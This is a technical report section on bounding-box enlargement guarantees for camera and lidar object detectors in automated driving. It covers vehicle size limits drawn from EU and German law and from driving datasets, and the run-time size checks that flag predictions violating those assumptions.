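Schuster and colleagues write that the measured factor is safe only if the detector behaves on new data as it did on the training data, and that their worst-case factor has no such condition. That is correct for the step from IoU to coverage, but the theorem also requires the IoU to be at least α on the road, where there are no labels to measure it. The evidence for this comes from labelled test data, so the argument still assumes that the detector's IoU on new data will be as good as it was on the test data. The theorem also does not apply to objects that the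 detector misses altogether, since they have no box to enlarge.

### How pessimistic the proved factor is

To compare the two kinds of factor, Schuster and colleagues used YOLOv5s, a small camera detector pretrained on a large collection of everyday photographs. They applied it to images from CARLA, a driving simulator, and measured how much wider each predicted box for a car had to be to cover its label. They took these measurements on the 738 training images.

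| IoU at least | Proved factor | Largest measured | Mean measured | Mean plus six standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.00 | 2.26 | 1.08 | 1.78 |
| 0.7 | 1.86 | 1.59 | 1.06 | 1.52 |
| 0.8 | 1.50 | 1.44 | 1.04 | 1.39 |
| 0.9 | 1.22 | 1.13 | 1.02 | 1.20 |

Most boxes needed almost no enlargement, but a few needed a great deal. At an IoU of 0.5, the largest measured factor is ten standard deviations above the mean. An engineer who used the mean plus six standard deviations would have left at least one car in the training images partly uncovered. Margins set this way are reliable for bell-shaped distributions, but these factors cluster near 1 and have a long tail of larger values. For an arbitrary distribution, Chebyshev's inequality guarantees only that fewer than 2.8% of cases lie beyond six standard deviations.

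The proved factor of 3 would be unusable in ordinary traffic. Suppose an automated vehicle and a car ahead in the next lane are each 1.8 metres wide and centred in lanes 3.5 metres wide. When tripled, the car's box reaches 2.7 metres from its centre, but the near side of the automated vehicle's path is only 2.6 metres away, so the planner would treat the car as an obstacle in its path. With the largest measured factor, 2.26, the box stops 57 centimetres short of that path.

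The proved factor of 3.0 is larger than the measured 2.26 because it covers an arrangement that did not occur in these images. The difference does not cover other failures, such as a box with an IoU of 0.3, which can need a factor of 5.67. Ratios on the road may also exceed the largest one found in a few hundred simulated images. Narrowing the gap safely requires a more accurate detector. At an IoU of 0.8, the proved and measured factors differ by only 0.06.

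Another approach is to train the detector to cover what matters instead of enlarging its boxes afterwards. In *Safety-Aligned 3D Object Detection*, Liao, Cheng and colleagues (2026) report simulations in which a detector's average precision had an absolute correlation of 0.70 with the collision rate, compared with 0.93 for a score that also counts how well the boxes cover the sides of objects that face the vehicle. They then trained SparseDrive, a network that both detects objects and plans a path, with a loss that gives more weight to the nearer parts of each object. Its average IoU fell slightly, from 43.97% to 43.51%, while its collision rate fell from 0.111% to 0.078%. Such training needs no maximum vehicle size, but it gives no guarantee for any particular box.

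### Sharing the margin with the planner

If the planner already keeps half a metre from every box, enlarging the box by the full factor makes the vehicle keep part of its distance twice. Schuster and colleagues therefore subtract the planner's share. Let W be the width of the predicted box in metres, X the planner buffer on each side, k the proved factor and r the smaller factor that the detector's software applies. The combined width is sufficient if

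r · W + 2X ≥ k · W, which means r ≥ k − 2X/W

The buffer is a fixed number of metres, while the enlargement that the theorem requires grows with W. For a predicted box 2 metres wide, a buffer of 0.5 metres reduces the factor by 0.5. For a box 10 metres wide, it reduces the factor by only 0.1. A designer who wants a single r for all boxes has to choose it for the widest one, W_max. The software must not shrink boxes either, so r is at least 1:

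r = max(k − 2X/W_max, 1)

For W_max, Schuster and colleagues take a car 7 metres long and 2.5 metres wide, which they say is the largest German traffic law allows. A camera sees the car at its widest when its diagonal, √(7² + 2.5²) ≈ 7.43 metres, lies across the line of sight, with the car turned about 20 degrees from side-on. With an IoU of at least 0.5 and a buffer of 0.5 metres, r is 3 − 1/7.43, or about 2.87. The buffer lowers r only slightly because the proved factor is so large. If the IoU never falls below 0.9, a buffer of a little over 0.8 metres makes any enlargement by the software unnecessary.

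Now suppose that the detector outputs a box 12.27 metres wide, the diagonal of a bus 12 metres long and 2.55 metres wide. The theorem asks for a total width of 3 · 12.27, or about 36.80 metres. With the unrounded factor of 2.8655, the software and the planner together provide 2.8655 · 12.27 + 1, or about 36.15 metres. The combined margin is about 0.65 metres short, or 33 centimetres on each side. In general, as long as r is above 1, the total shortfall is

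2X · (W/W_max − 1)

The shortfall depends on the buffer and on how far the box exceeds the limit, but not on the IoU. A planner with twice the buffer would have twice the shortfall.

The enlarged box can cover the whole bus even when it is smaller than the theorem requires. A predicted box 12.27 metres wide needs the full factor of 3 only if its label is twice as wide, about 24.5 metres. If the detector predicts the bus's width correctly and the IoU is at least 0.5, the enlarged box covers the bus with metres to spare.

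The IoU premise protects any vehicle that appears no wider than W_max/α, which is 14.9 metres in this example. If the predicted box is at most 7.43 metres wide, the combined margin meets the theorem's requirement, whatever the width of the real vehicle. If the box is wider, it is more than half as wide as any vehicle within this limit, and the enlargement covers the rest. An 18-metre articulated bus exceeds the limit. Its diagonal is 18.18 metres, and if the predicted box covers exactly half of that, flush with one end, the enlarged box and the buffer together leave 11 centimetres of the bus outside.

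A more accurate detector makes the size limit matter more. At an IoU of at least 0.9, the protected range ends at 7.43/0.9, or about 8.3 metres. If the designer then relies on the 0.8-metre buffer alone, the margin does not grow with the vehicle, so an ordinary 12-metre bus can stick out by 40 centimetres when the predicted box covers 90% of its visible width.

### Predicted width and real width

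The W in the formula is the width of the predicted box, but Schuster and colleagues take W_max from real cars. At an IoU of 0.5, a car that appears 7.43 metres wide can receive a box 14.9 metres wide. The guarantee still holds under the IoU premise, because limiting either width to 7.43 metres is enough.

For a monitor, however, the difference matters as much as in the lidar case. A program that compares predicted widths with 7.43 metres would raise an alarm for some cars that are within the limit, and it would accept a 5.5-metre box around the rear part of a 12-metre bus. When the camera sees the bus from the side, the IoU of that box is at most 0.46, so the theorem no longer applies. If the box is flush with the rear of the bus, the front 87 centimetres remain outside even after the enlargement and the buffer.

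The predicted width in metres is also less certain for a camera than for a lidar, because a camera measures width only in pixels and the software needs the distance to convert it to metres. Schuster and colleagues assume flat ground, which lets software estimate the distance from how far the lower edge of the box lies below the horizon. For example, if a camera is 1.4 metres above the road and has a focal length of 1,000 pixels, an object whose box has its lower edge 40 pixels below the horizon is 35 metres away, and a box width of 212 pixels corresponds to 7.4 metres. If the detector places the lower edge 4 pixels too low, the estimates fall to 32 metres and 6.7 metres.

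A designer could avoid assuming a maximum width by calculating r for each box, as is possible in the lidar proof. However, r would then depend on the estimated distance, and the enlargement would be too small for an object that seems closer than it is. In this example the error is only about 10 centimetres in total, but the designer would have replaced an assumption about vehicle sizes with one about distance measurement that fails on hills and for loads that overhang the road.

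### A planner that measures each obstacle

Some planners estimate the size of each obstacle from sensor data instead of using a maximum size for its class. *SANDO* (Kondo, Tordesillas and colleagues, 2026) presents such a planner for drones that fly among moving obstacles. It proves that the planned path avoids every tracked obstacle until the end of the current plan. The proof assumes that each obstacle stays below a known speed, that the error in its estimated position is at most ε along each axis, and that the drone follows its path exactly. It also assumes that the estimated box is at least as large as the obstacle along every axis.

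Engineers set the speed limit in advance, at 0.6 metres per second for the test flights with moving obstacles. To estimate sizes, the software groups the lidar or depth-camera points that belong to moving objects into clusters, measures the extent of each cluster along the three axes and smooths it over time. The planner then enlarges the resulting box by the distance the obstacle could travel, by ε and by the size of the drone.

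A sensor usually sees only one face of an object, so the cluster can be much shorter than the object. Kondo and colleagues name the case of an elongated object seen end-on, for which the size assumption fails and a collision becomes possible. They show that the proof still works if, along each axis,

(error in the centre) + (true half-length) ≤ (estimated half-length) + ε

The condition can therefore hold despite an error in position if the box is large enough, or despite a slightly small box if the position is accurate. But when the drone sees an object end-on, the two errors occur together. Suppose the drone approaches an object 2 metres long and its sensor registers only the nearest 0.3 metres. The estimated half-length is 0.15 metres instead of 1 metre, and the estimated centre is 0.85 metres too close, so the left side of the condition is 1.85 metres. With the ε of 0.3 metres that the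 researchers used on the real drone, the right side is 0.45 metres. The far end of the object therefore extends 1.4 metres beyond the box, even with ε added.

The flights hardly tested this assumption. The researchers flew the drone 12 times among moving obstacles without a collision, but the foam obstacles were only about 0.3 metres across, so a sensor that saw only the front face would have missed at most about 0.3 metres of depth. In the four flights with motion-capture measurements, the average position error was between 0.29 and 0.43 metres. That error alone nearly equalled or exceeded ε. Kondo and colleagues therefore state that the formal guarantee does not strictly hold on the real drone.

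In simulation, the drone reached its goal without a collision in all 30 flights among moving obstacles when the software received the obstacles' true positions. When the software relied on a simulated depth camera, the drone succeeded with the best settings in 80% of flights in the easiest environment and 40% in the hardest. Flights failed mainly because the software detected obstacles too late, which no size estimate can correct.

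If the system measures each obstacle, the designer does not have to guess the size of the largest one, but the assumption becomes harder to monitor. Software can check a predicted width against 7.43 metres with one comparison, but to check that an estimated box is at least as large as the obstacle, it would need the obstacle's true extent, including the sides hidden from the sensor.

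## Choosing the size limit: vehicle law, training data and real traffic

Engineers have to choose the size limits in the box proofs in advance. Cheng's lidar example uses 6 by 2.5 metres, and the camera argument of Schuster and colleagues uses 7 by 2.5 metres. Vehicle law, an obvious source for such limits, allows lorries and buses far larger than either example. Training data, the other obvious source, are a better guide to the average vehicle than to the largest one.

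### Legal maximum sizes

In the European Union, the Council of the European Union's *Council Directive 96/53/EC* (1996) limits the dimensions of lorries and buses. As amended up to 2020, it sets these maximum lengths:

| Vehicle | Maximum length |
|---|---|
| Lorry, or any other motor vehicle except a bus | 12.00 m |
| Two-axle bus | 13.50 m |
| Bus with three or more axles | 15.00 m |
| Articulated lorry | 16.50 m |
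| Articulated bus | 18.75 m |
| Road train (lorry with trailer) | 18.75 m |

The maximum width is 2.55 metres, or 2.60 metres for temperature-controlled bodies, so the 2.5 metres in both proofs is slightly too small for a full-width lorry. Assumption A1 in the five-node argument, that no vehicle is longer than 6 metres, is false on any motorway that carries articulated lorries. It could be true only of cars, and the argument would then need to cover all other vehicles separately.

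Germany implements the Directive's limits in its vehicle regulation, the StVZO, and elsewhere (Bundesrat, *Verordnung zur Änderung straßenverkehrsrechtlicher Vorschriften*, 2020). German authorities also permit larger vehicles. An exemption can cover single vehicles up to 15 metres long, articulated lorries up to 23 metres long, and widths up to 3 metres (Formularserver Bayern, *Erlaubnis nach § 29 Abs. 3 StVO*, 2023). The federal transport ministry allows lorry-and-trailer combinations up to 24 metres long on listed routes (BMVI, *Lang-Lkw*, 2020). The ordinary limits may change, as EU governments were still negotiating amendments to the Directive in October 2025 (Council of the European Union, *Proposal for a Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2025).

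A vehicle can also take up more space than its legal length and width suggest. The *Straßenverkehrs-Zulassungs-Ordnung* (StVZO; Bundesministerium der Justiz und für Verbraucherschutz, 2022) allows no tolerance on its limits, but its method of measuring length leaves out tail lifts, tow couplings and the current collectors of electric vehicles. A planner has to avoid those parts too.

The same regulation requires vehicle combinations to be measured in a straight line, but articulated vehicles bend. Suppose an articulated bus has two sections, each 9 metres long and 2.55 metres wide, and bends by 45 degrees at the joint. The smallest rectangle that contains it is 17.6 metres long and 5.8 metres wide, more than twice the width of the bus. Annotators can avoid such boxes by labelling the two sections separately, but then the detector has to find both.

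Schuster and colleagues attribute the 7-metre limit for cars to German traffic law but cite no provision. The Directive has no separate limit for cars. Austrian law, as JUSLINE publishes it, sets a general limit of 12 metres for motor vehicles, with exceptions for buses and articulated vehicles but no lower figure for cars. The StVZO does set a lower limit, but it is 4 metres and applies to motorcycles and light three- and four-wheelers. Seven metres is therefore better treated as an engineer's estimate of the longest car. The theorem holds for any maximum engineers choose, but a safety case cannot cite the law as evidence that no car on the road is longer than 7 metres.

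### What the datasets count as a car

Datasets contain measured sizes, but the figures depend on which vehicles the annotators counted as cars. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Train in Germany, Test in The USA*, compared five public driving datasets and calculated the mean size of the labelled boxes in the car class:

| Dataset | Recorded in | Mean length × width | Vehicles outside the car class |
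|---|---|---|---|
| KITTI | Karlsruhe | 3.89 × 1.62 m | Trucks and other separate classes |
| Argoverse | Miami, Pittsburgh | 4.51 × 1.96 m | Large vehicles, buses, trailers |
| nuScenes | Boston, Singapore | 4.64 × 1.96 m | Trucks, buses, trailers, construction vehicles |
| Lyft | Palo Alto | 4.73 × 1.91 m | Trucks, buses, emergency and other vehicles |
| Waymo | Phoenix, Mountain View, San Francisco | 4.80 × 2.11 m | None |

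Waymo's annotators used one class for all kinds of vehicles, so a size limit for "cars" in a detector trained on Waymo has to cover buses and lorries. The other datasets define their vehicle classes differently. For example, Ford's F-Series pickups are cars in Argoverse, but some of them are trucks in nuScenes. Datasets with a separate trailer class may also split an articulated lorry into two boxes, each much shorter than the whole vehicle.

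None of these means is close to 6 metres, but a mean is a poor guide to the size of the largest vehicles. If one in every 46 vehicles in the Waymo data were a 12-metre bus and the other vehicles averaged 4.64 metres, like the cars in nuScenes, the bus would raise the mean to 4.80. An engineer who set the limit from the mean, even with a generous allowance, could easily overlook that bus. Engineers have to measure the share of vehicles above a proposed limit, separately for each class and each place where the system will operate.

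Wang and colleagues found that the average car sold over four years was 4.40 metres long in Germany and 5.15 metres long in the United States. A limit of 6 metres is therefore 1.6 metres above the German average but only 0.85 metres above the American one. The F-Series, the best-selling vehicle in the United States at the time, is about 5.3 metres long.

Trucks routinely exceed both limits. *Fixing the Twin, Not the Detector* (Chen and Kuo, 2026) reports that the median labelled truck at an intersection in Los Angeles measured 7.8 by 2.8 metres, in a class that included vans and buses. At least half of these vehicles were therefore longer than either limit allows. The labelled width may include mirrors or some slack around the vehicle, but the planner receives boxes from a detector trained or evaluated on such labels.

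### How training data affect predicted sizes

The sizes in the training data also influence what a detector predicts elsewhere. Wang and colleagues trained two lidar detectors, PointRCNN and PIXOR (the basis of Cheng's design), on each of the five datasets and tested each trained version on all five. They counted a detection as correct if its IoU with the label was at least 0.7.

For clearly visible cars within 30 metres, the PIXOR detector's average precision in the bird's-eye view was 87% when it was trained and tested on the same dataset, whether KITTI or Waymo. It fell to 28% when PIXOR was trained on KITTI and tested on Waymo, and to 10% in the opposite direction. Differences between the lidars explain part of this loss, since resampling every scan to the same number of points raised the 10% to 29%.

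They then used PointRCNN to find out what else had gone wrong. When they lowered the required IoU to about 0.4, the versions trained on other datasets did about as well on KITTI as the version trained on KITTI itself. The detectors were therefore finding the cars but drawing poor boxes around them. When the researchers replaced the size of each predicted box with the true size, leaving its position and heading unchanged, most of the lost precision returned.

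True sizes are not available on the road, so the paper tests three corrections that need less information. The simplest adds the difference between the two datasets' mean car sizes to the size of every predicted box. The second, statistical normalization, resizes each labelled car in the training data, along with the laser points inside it, by the same difference, and then trains the detector further on the altered scans. The third trains the detector further on ten labelled scenes from the new place. The table gives average precision in the bird's-eye view and in three dimensions, where height also counts.

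| PointRCNN version | KITTI to Waymo | Waymo to KITTI |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 45% / 12% | 52% / 13% |
| Mean difference added to predictions | 86% / 16% | 64% / 4% |
| Statistical normalization | 85% / 53% | 82% / 49% |
| Ten labelled scenes | 87% / 71% | 81% / 67% |
| True sizes inserted | 90% / 77% | 86% / 78% |
| Trained on the target dataset | 90% / 85% | 88% / 83% |

Statistical normalization recovered 39 of the 45 percentage points lost in the bird's-eye view when moving from KITTI to Waymo, but only 41 of the 73 lost in three dimensions. Adding the mean size difference to the predictions was less reliable. The detector already adjusts its boxes somewhat to the laser points, so adding the full difference can overcorrect.

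The method also depends on using the right mean sizes. When Wang and colleagues took them from national sales figures instead of the datasets' own labels, a detector trained on KITTI and tested on Waymo had a three-dimensional precision of 23% instead of 53%. According to the sales figures, American cars were 15 centimetres wider than German ones, but the boxes in Waymo were 49 centimetres wider than those in KITTI. One likely reason is that Waymo's car class includes much more than cars. Between datasets from the United States, whose mean sizes are similar, normalization helped less and sometimes reduced precision.

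Size matters so much because a sensor usually sees only one side of a car, as with the drone's obstacles. From directly behind, a lidar can measure the width but not the length, which the network has to estimate from the cars in its training data. When Wang and colleagues ran a Waymo-trained detector on KITTI, where the cars are smaller, its boxes stayed close to the sizes in Waymo.

The two directions in the table start with similar losses but affect containment differently. A detector trained on large American cars tends to mark free space as occupied in Germany, while one trained on small German cars can leave parts of American cars uncovered.

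Suppose a vehicle with a detector trained on KITTI approaches a 4.80-metre car from behind. The detector places the rear edge of the box correctly but predicts KITTI's mean length of 3.89 metres, so the box ends 91 centimetres short of the front bumper. The fixed enlargement in the lidar example adds 46 centimetres at each end, which leaves the front 45 centimetres of the car outside the box. Containment fails even though the car and its box are both well under 6 metres long, because the true length is 23% greater than the predicted length and the proof allows only 4.7%. A correct size limit does not protect against a detector that underestimates the length of ordinary cars, and a monitor that only checks for long boxes would miss the error.

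### Correcting sizes in a simulated dataset

Later research has extended the idea of resizing objects in the training data. Another approach is self-training, as in ST3D, where a detector labels recordings from the new place and then learns from its own labels. Chen and Kuo could not use self-training because the competition they entered allowed training only on simulated data. The task was to detect road users with fixed roadside lidars at two real intersections, in Hannover and Los Angeles, after training on simulated copies of those intersections.

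The simulated cars for Hannover were too small, at 3.4 by 1.4 metres compared with 4.0 by 1.8 metres for the real ones. Chen and Kuo first gave every predicted car box the median size of the real labels and moved it down by 13 centimetres. These changes raised the average precision for cars by 4.1 percentage points on validation data and 2.7 points on the test data. Chen and Kuo later corrected the training data by enlarging the simulated objects and giving them more laser points. The average precision for cars of three individual detectors rose from about 56% to 63%.

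A median-sized box works well for a competition scored on average precision but badly for containment. Half of all cars are at least as long as the median, and a 5-metre car would get a box a metre too short. Comparing box size with a limit is also pointless if every car gets the same size of box, because the result is always the same.

Corrections based on a few vehicles can fail on new data. In Hannover, an adjustment to the length of truck boxes gained 9.6 points on the validation data but lost 2.1 points on the test data. Chen and Kuo attribute this to a handful of physical trucks that dominated the validation results. A maximum size is harder to estimate from such data than a typical size, because it depends on the rarest vehicles.

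The Hannover recordings also contain a real case of a wrong assumption about vehicle shape. In 100 validation frames, 13% of the truck labels measured 8.1 by 5.6 metres, wider than any box the detector could output. A bent articulated vehicle could produce a label that wide, and so could an annotation error. The data contain so few trucks that all these labels may belong to one vehicle. Chen and Kuo responded by adding a rule that does not depend on the predicted size. Under each truck or bus box, the software collects the connected laser points and fits a rectangle to those at least 2 metres above the ground. If the rectangle is at least 4 metres wide, the software outputs it as an additional truck. Average precision for trucks on these frames rose from 3.7% to 5.8%, which is still far too low to rely on the detector to find trucks.

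### The cost of a larger limit

An engineer could avoid most violations by adopting the legal maximum, but the lidar proof uses the same fixed enlargement for every box, so a limit that covers a road train also widens the box of a small car. The next table uses the tolerances of the earlier lidar example, including heading errors of up to 10 degrees. It places the automated vehicle and the car in the next lane as in the camera example, 1.7 metres apart.

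| Size limit | Basis | Enlargement on each side | Free space left between the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 × 2.5 m | Cheng's example | 0.73 m | 0.97 m |
| 7 × 2.5 m | Estimate for the longest car | 0.82 m | 0.88 m |
| 12 × 2.55 m | EU maximum for a lorry | 1.27 m | 0.43 m |
| 16.5 × 2.55 m | EU maximum for an articulated lorry | 1.68 m | 0.02 m |
| 18.75 × 2.55 m | EU maximum for a road train | 1.89 m | None (0.19 m overlap) |

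The automated vehicle could hardly drive in traffic with a limit of either 18.75 or 16.5 metres. With 18.75 metres, the box of every car in the next lane would extend into the automated vehicle. With 16.5 metres, the boxes would just fit, but a planner buffer of 30 centimetres would need more than the remaining space.

A limit of 6 or 7 metres leaves enough room, but vehicles in real traffic often exceed it. If one vehicle in 20 is a truck, with sizes like those at the Los Angeles intersection, then at least one vehicle in 40 is longer than 7 metres. An automated car that encounters 1,000 vehicles an hour would meet at least 25 that exceed the limit, too many to stop for each time.

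Engineers can reduce the conflict by using separate limits for cars and for larger vehicles, but safety then depends on the predicted class. In the Hannover validation data, about 10% of the labelled cars matched only a box that the detector had classed as a van, bus or truck. That mistake is harmless for containment because the car gets the larger margin, but a truck classed as a car would get the smaller one. Separate limits also require consistent labels, and Chen and Kuo found that half of the van labels in their 100 frames had the dimensions of a car. Separate limits are impossible with a detector trained on Waymo's single vehicle class.

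A more accurate heading helps without relying on the class. If heading errors never exceeded 3 degrees, a limit of 18.75 metres would require only 0.71 metres on each side, about as much as a 6-metre limit requires at 10 degrees. However, a single heading does not describe an articulated bus while it is bent, so articulated vehicles would still need separate treatment.

The conflict is much smaller in the camera argument of Schuster and colleagues, because it scales each box by a factor. With an IoU of at least 0.5 and a planner buffer of half a metre, replacing the 7-metre car with an 18.75-metre road train raises the factor only from 2.87 to 2.95. For a box 2 metres wide, this adds 8 centimetres on each side. An engineer who can accept a factor of 2.87 has little reason to keep the 7-metre limit.

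## Checking predicted sizes at run time, and what the check misses

Whatever size limit engineers choose, some vehicles will exceed it. Cheng therefore asks for a run-time check for predictions larger than the assumed 6 by 2.5 metres. *Connected Vehicle Perception Monitoring* (Castelino, Rothemann and colleagues, 2024) notes that UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous vehicles, recommends monitoring violations of design assumptions in general. The size check takes a few lines of code, but it tests only one of the two conditions on which the lidar guarantee depends.

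### The check as an algorithm

For every lidar frame, the program does the following:

1. Take each box whose confidence passes the detection threshold, before any merging or enlargement, and convert the network's outputs into a length and a width in metres.
2. Look up the size limit from which engineers calculated the enlargement for that box's class.
3. Unless both the length and the width are within the limit, raise a violation.
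4. Log the frame, the class, the raw outputs, the limit, and how far the fixed enlargement falls short of what the proof requires for this box.

The conversion in step 1 is easy to get wrong because the network outputs logarithms. Suppose the detector uses base 10 but the monitor is written for natural logarithms. The monitor would convert the output for a 12-metre bus, 1.08, to 2.9 metres, and would accept every vehicle up to 62 metres long. Engineers can catch this mistake by testing the monitor with an artificial box that exceeds the limit.

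The wording of step 3 also matters, because a fault may make the network output "not a number". In most programming languages, the tests "above 6 metres" and "at most 6 metres" are both false for that value. A program that raises an alarm if the length is above 6 metres would therefore miss the fault, while one that raises an alarm unless the length is at most 6 metres would catch it.

The shortfall in step 4 separates trivial violations from serious ones. With the tolerances of the earlier lidar example, the fixed enlargement falls short by less than a centimetre on each side for a box with a predicted length of 6.1 metres, but by 55 centimetres for a box of 12 by 2.55 metres.

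### Which boxes to check

The program has to check boxes before merging because a merged box can exceed the limit even when none of its parts does. Cheng tried non-max-inclusion on KITTI and found that the merged box for a single vehicle had to include up to 20 boxes. The prototype enlarged the most confident box in steps of 5% in length and 10% in width until it contained all the others, which could add 30% to the length and 60% to the width. A car predicted as 4.5 by 1.8 metres could get a merged box of about 5.9 by 2.9 metres. A check after merging would report a violation for this ordinary car, although every original box met the proof's size condition.

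A check that runs after ordinary non-max suppression can also miss a violation. Suppose the detector predicts two boxes for a bus, one 11 metres long with a confidence of 0.85 and, inside it, one 5.8 metres long with a confidence of 0.95. Their IoU is about 0.53, so suppression with a typical overlap threshold would delete the longer box, and the check would be applied only to the shorter one.

The proof applies to single frames, so the check should use the predictions from each frame. Many systems also use a tracker, which links detections of the same object over time and may smooth its estimated size. A smoothed length can stay below 6 metres even when individual predictions exceed 6 metres. Tracks are still useful for grouping log entries. A bus in view for 20 seconds, at ten frames per second and 20 boxes per frame, could cause 4,000 violations, which the software can combine into one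 entry. The software can also keep the largest recent length for each track, because a rigid vehicle does not shrink from 11 metres to 5.8 between frames. This helps when the detector occasionally underestimates a vehicle's length, but not when it does so in every frame.

If cars and trucks have separate limits, the check can catch some classification errors. A 12-metre truck that the detector measures correctly but classes as a car exceeds the car limit, whereas a single limit of 18.75 metres would let it pass. But the detector may change an object's class from frame to frame, and the enlargement changes with it. With the limits from the earlier table, it would jump between 0.73 and 1.89 metres on each side. A cautious design would use the largest limit among the track's recent classes.

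When a camera captures only part of a vehicle, such as 4 metres of a 12-metre bus, the box can fit the visible part perfectly and pass the check. *PerceMon* (Balakrishnan, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2021), a tool for monitoring detectors and trackers, excludes objects near the image edge from one of its rules because objects that leave the view would cause false alarms. A size check that skipped these objects would in effect assume that they are within the limit, so the monitor should record their size as unknown instead.

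Software can sometimes recover the missing part of an object. *Check Your Blind Spots* (Pham Cong, Nguyen et al., 2026) describes a camera system that examines the whole image at low resolution and selected regions at higher resolution. When the border of a selected region cuts through a bounding box, the software reruns the detector on a larger region, up to twice. It skips this step if the object could not affect braking however far it extended. When an object extends past the edge of the full camera image, only another sensor or a later frame can help.

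A lorry with a trailer may produce two boxes that are each within the limit. Suppose the limit is 12 metres, the lorry is 9 metres long, the trailer is 8 metres long, and the gap between them is 1.75 metres. If annotators label the two parts separately, the guarantee can hold for each part, but it does not cover the drawbar between them. Enlarging each box by 0.56 metres at each end still leaves 0.63 metres of the gap marked as free, although a planner that allows for the width of its own car would not route the car through it. If annotators label the combination as one object 18.75 metres long, neither box comes close to covering it, and the check still passes.

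### Four combinations of real and predicted size

The next table assumes a limit of 6 metres and the fixed enlargement from the lidar example.

| Real length | Predicted length | Example | Violation raised | Coverage by the enlarged box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Within limit | Within limit | 4.5 m car predicted as 4.6 m | No | Guaranteed if all errors are within tolerance |
| Within limit | Above limit | 5.9 m van predicted as 6.1 m | Yes | Very likely, but up to 1 cm short of the guarantee on each side |
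| Above limit | Above limit | 12 m bus predicted as 11.8 m | Yes | Not guaranteed with the fixed enlargement |
| Above limit | Within limit | 12 m bus predicted as 5.8 m | No | Fails by several metres |

The alarm for the van is correct about the detector's output but false about the world.

The bus predicted as 5.8 metres long is the dangerous case. If the box starts at the rear bumper, the fixed enlargement extends it to 6.3 metres from the rear, leaving the front 5.7 metres of the bus uncovered. A planner buffer of 30 centimetres reduces this to 5.4 metres. If the box is centred on the bus, about 2.6 metres stick out at each end before the buffer is applied.

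This result does not contradict the proof. Lemma 1 and the size limit together have the form

(all errors within tolerance) ∧ (predicted size within the limit) ⇒ (fixed enlargement covers the label)

The monitor correctly accepts the predicted size of this bus because it is within the limit, but the errors are far outside the tolerance. The base-10 logarithms of 12 and 5.8 differ by 0.32, while the example allows 0.02. If the box starts at the rear bumper, its centre is also 3.1 metres from the centre of the bus. The loss would show both errors, but the monitor can't calculate it without a label.

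A different threshold would not solve the problem either. A rule that uses only the predicted length cannot accept a van correctly predicted as 5.8 metres long and reject a bus wrongly predicted as the same length. A limit of 5.5 metres would catch this bus, but it would also raise an alarm for the van and would still accept a bus predicted as 5.4 metres.

A vehicle above the size limit is not always dangerous when the detector predicts a size below it. If the detector predicts 5.95 metres for a van that is 6.2 metres long, the error is within the 4.7% tolerance, and the enlarged box covers the label as long as the other errors are also within tolerance. The danger depends on the prediction error, which the monitor cannot measure.

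The check may be least reliable for the vehicles it is meant to catch, such as buses. Detectors tend to predict sizes learned in training even for unfamiliar vehicles, and Cheng's detector was trained only on KITTI's car class. A detector like this may therefore rarely output a box as long as a bus, even when it encounters many buses.

Over time, the log can reveal this problem when it is systematic, even though no individual check would find it. By the earlier estimate for a 7-metre limit, a car in busy traffic should record at least 25 long vehicles an hour. An hour without any violations would suggest that the detector is missing long vehicles or underestimating their length. Engineers need a separate traffic count for this comparison, and the comparison cannot identify which box was wrong.

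### Recomputing the enlargement after a violation

When the check finds a violation, the software can often restore the guarantee immediately by using the formulas of Lemma 1 to calculate the enlargement for that box before merging. For a bus predicted as 12 by 2.55 metres, the software then extends the box by the 1.27 metres on each side that the lemma requires, instead of 0.73. The enlarged box covers the label if the errors are within tolerance.

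However, the larger box restricts the planner. If the bus and the automated vehicle are centred in neighbouring lanes, as in the earlier examples, the real gap between them is 1.33 metres. The fixed enlargement leaves 60 centimetres free, but the recomputed one leaves only 5 centimetres, so a planner with a 30-centimetre buffer would have to move the vehicle over within its lane or keep it behind the bus. If heading errors never exceeded 3 degrees, the recomputed box would leave 80 centimetres free.

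This still enlarges boxes much less overall than raising the limit for every vehicle, because ordinary cars keep their smaller ones. In the earlier camera example, the same step raises the factor for a 12-metre bus only from 2.87 to 2.92.

Recomputing the enlargement works only if the predicted size is roughly right. An unusually long prediction may mean that the vehicle is of a kind that was rare in the training data, which makes the error tolerance especially doubtful. An implausible prediction, such as a box 40 metres long and 2.5 metres wide, would be enlarged by 3.8 metres on each side and could block an entire road. Engineers could set a second threshold near the length of the longest legal vehicle and treat any longer prediction as a probable detection fault. Recomputing doesn't help with the bus predicted to be 5.8 metres long, because the formulas give slightly less than the fixed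 enlargement.

### An oversized box that caused hard braking

Pham Cong and colleagues describe a recording from Argoverse 2 in which their low-resolution detector drew a single oversized box around several distant vehicles, and the braking controller selected hard braking. The system is designed to re-examine detections that cause braking. At higher resolution, the detector replaced the large box with a separate box for each vehicle, and the controller returned to maintaining speed, which was correct according to the annotations.

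An oversized box could cause braking by extending sideways into the vehicle's path, which the controller takes to be 2.4 metres wide. A box that is too tall could also make the object seem closer, because the software estimates distance partly from the height of the box and a typical height for the class. At a speed of 10 metres per second, the controller calculates a deceleration of 0.9 m/s² for an object 60 metres away, which is too little to trigger braking. For one 20 metres away, it calculates 3.6 m/s², just above the threshold for hard braking.

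A size limit could miss such a box because the error in distance also affects the estimated width. Suppose a group of vehicles 60 metres away is 12 metres wide, and the camera has a focal length of 1,000 pixels. The box around the group is 200 pixels wide. If the software places it at 20 metres, it calculates a width of only 4 metres. That is well within a limit of 7.43 metres, so the monitor would not distinguish the group from one ordinary car nearby.

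Re-examining the image also reduced unnecessary braking across the whole dataset. In the Argoverse 2 tests, 63% of the low-resolution system's braking episodes were necessary. Re-examination raised this to 77%, with the same learned methods for estimating distance and closing speed. The system braked in about 78% of the episodes that required it, compared with 77% before. A second look at higher resolution is therefore a sensible response to a suspicious box, although both looks use the same camera and can share its errors.

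### Rules that compare several boxes or frames

The size check is one of many rules that software can apply to a detector's output. *Safety Validation of Autonomous Vehicles using Assertion Checking* (Harper, Chance and colleagues, 2021) classifies rules for automated driving by when they have to hold. The size limit is an invariant, a rule that has to hold at every time step. Other rules concern the time before or after an event, such as a requirement that a car has been indicating for five seconds before it enters an exit lane. Rules for perception can also compare a box with earlier boxes or with other boxes in the same frame.

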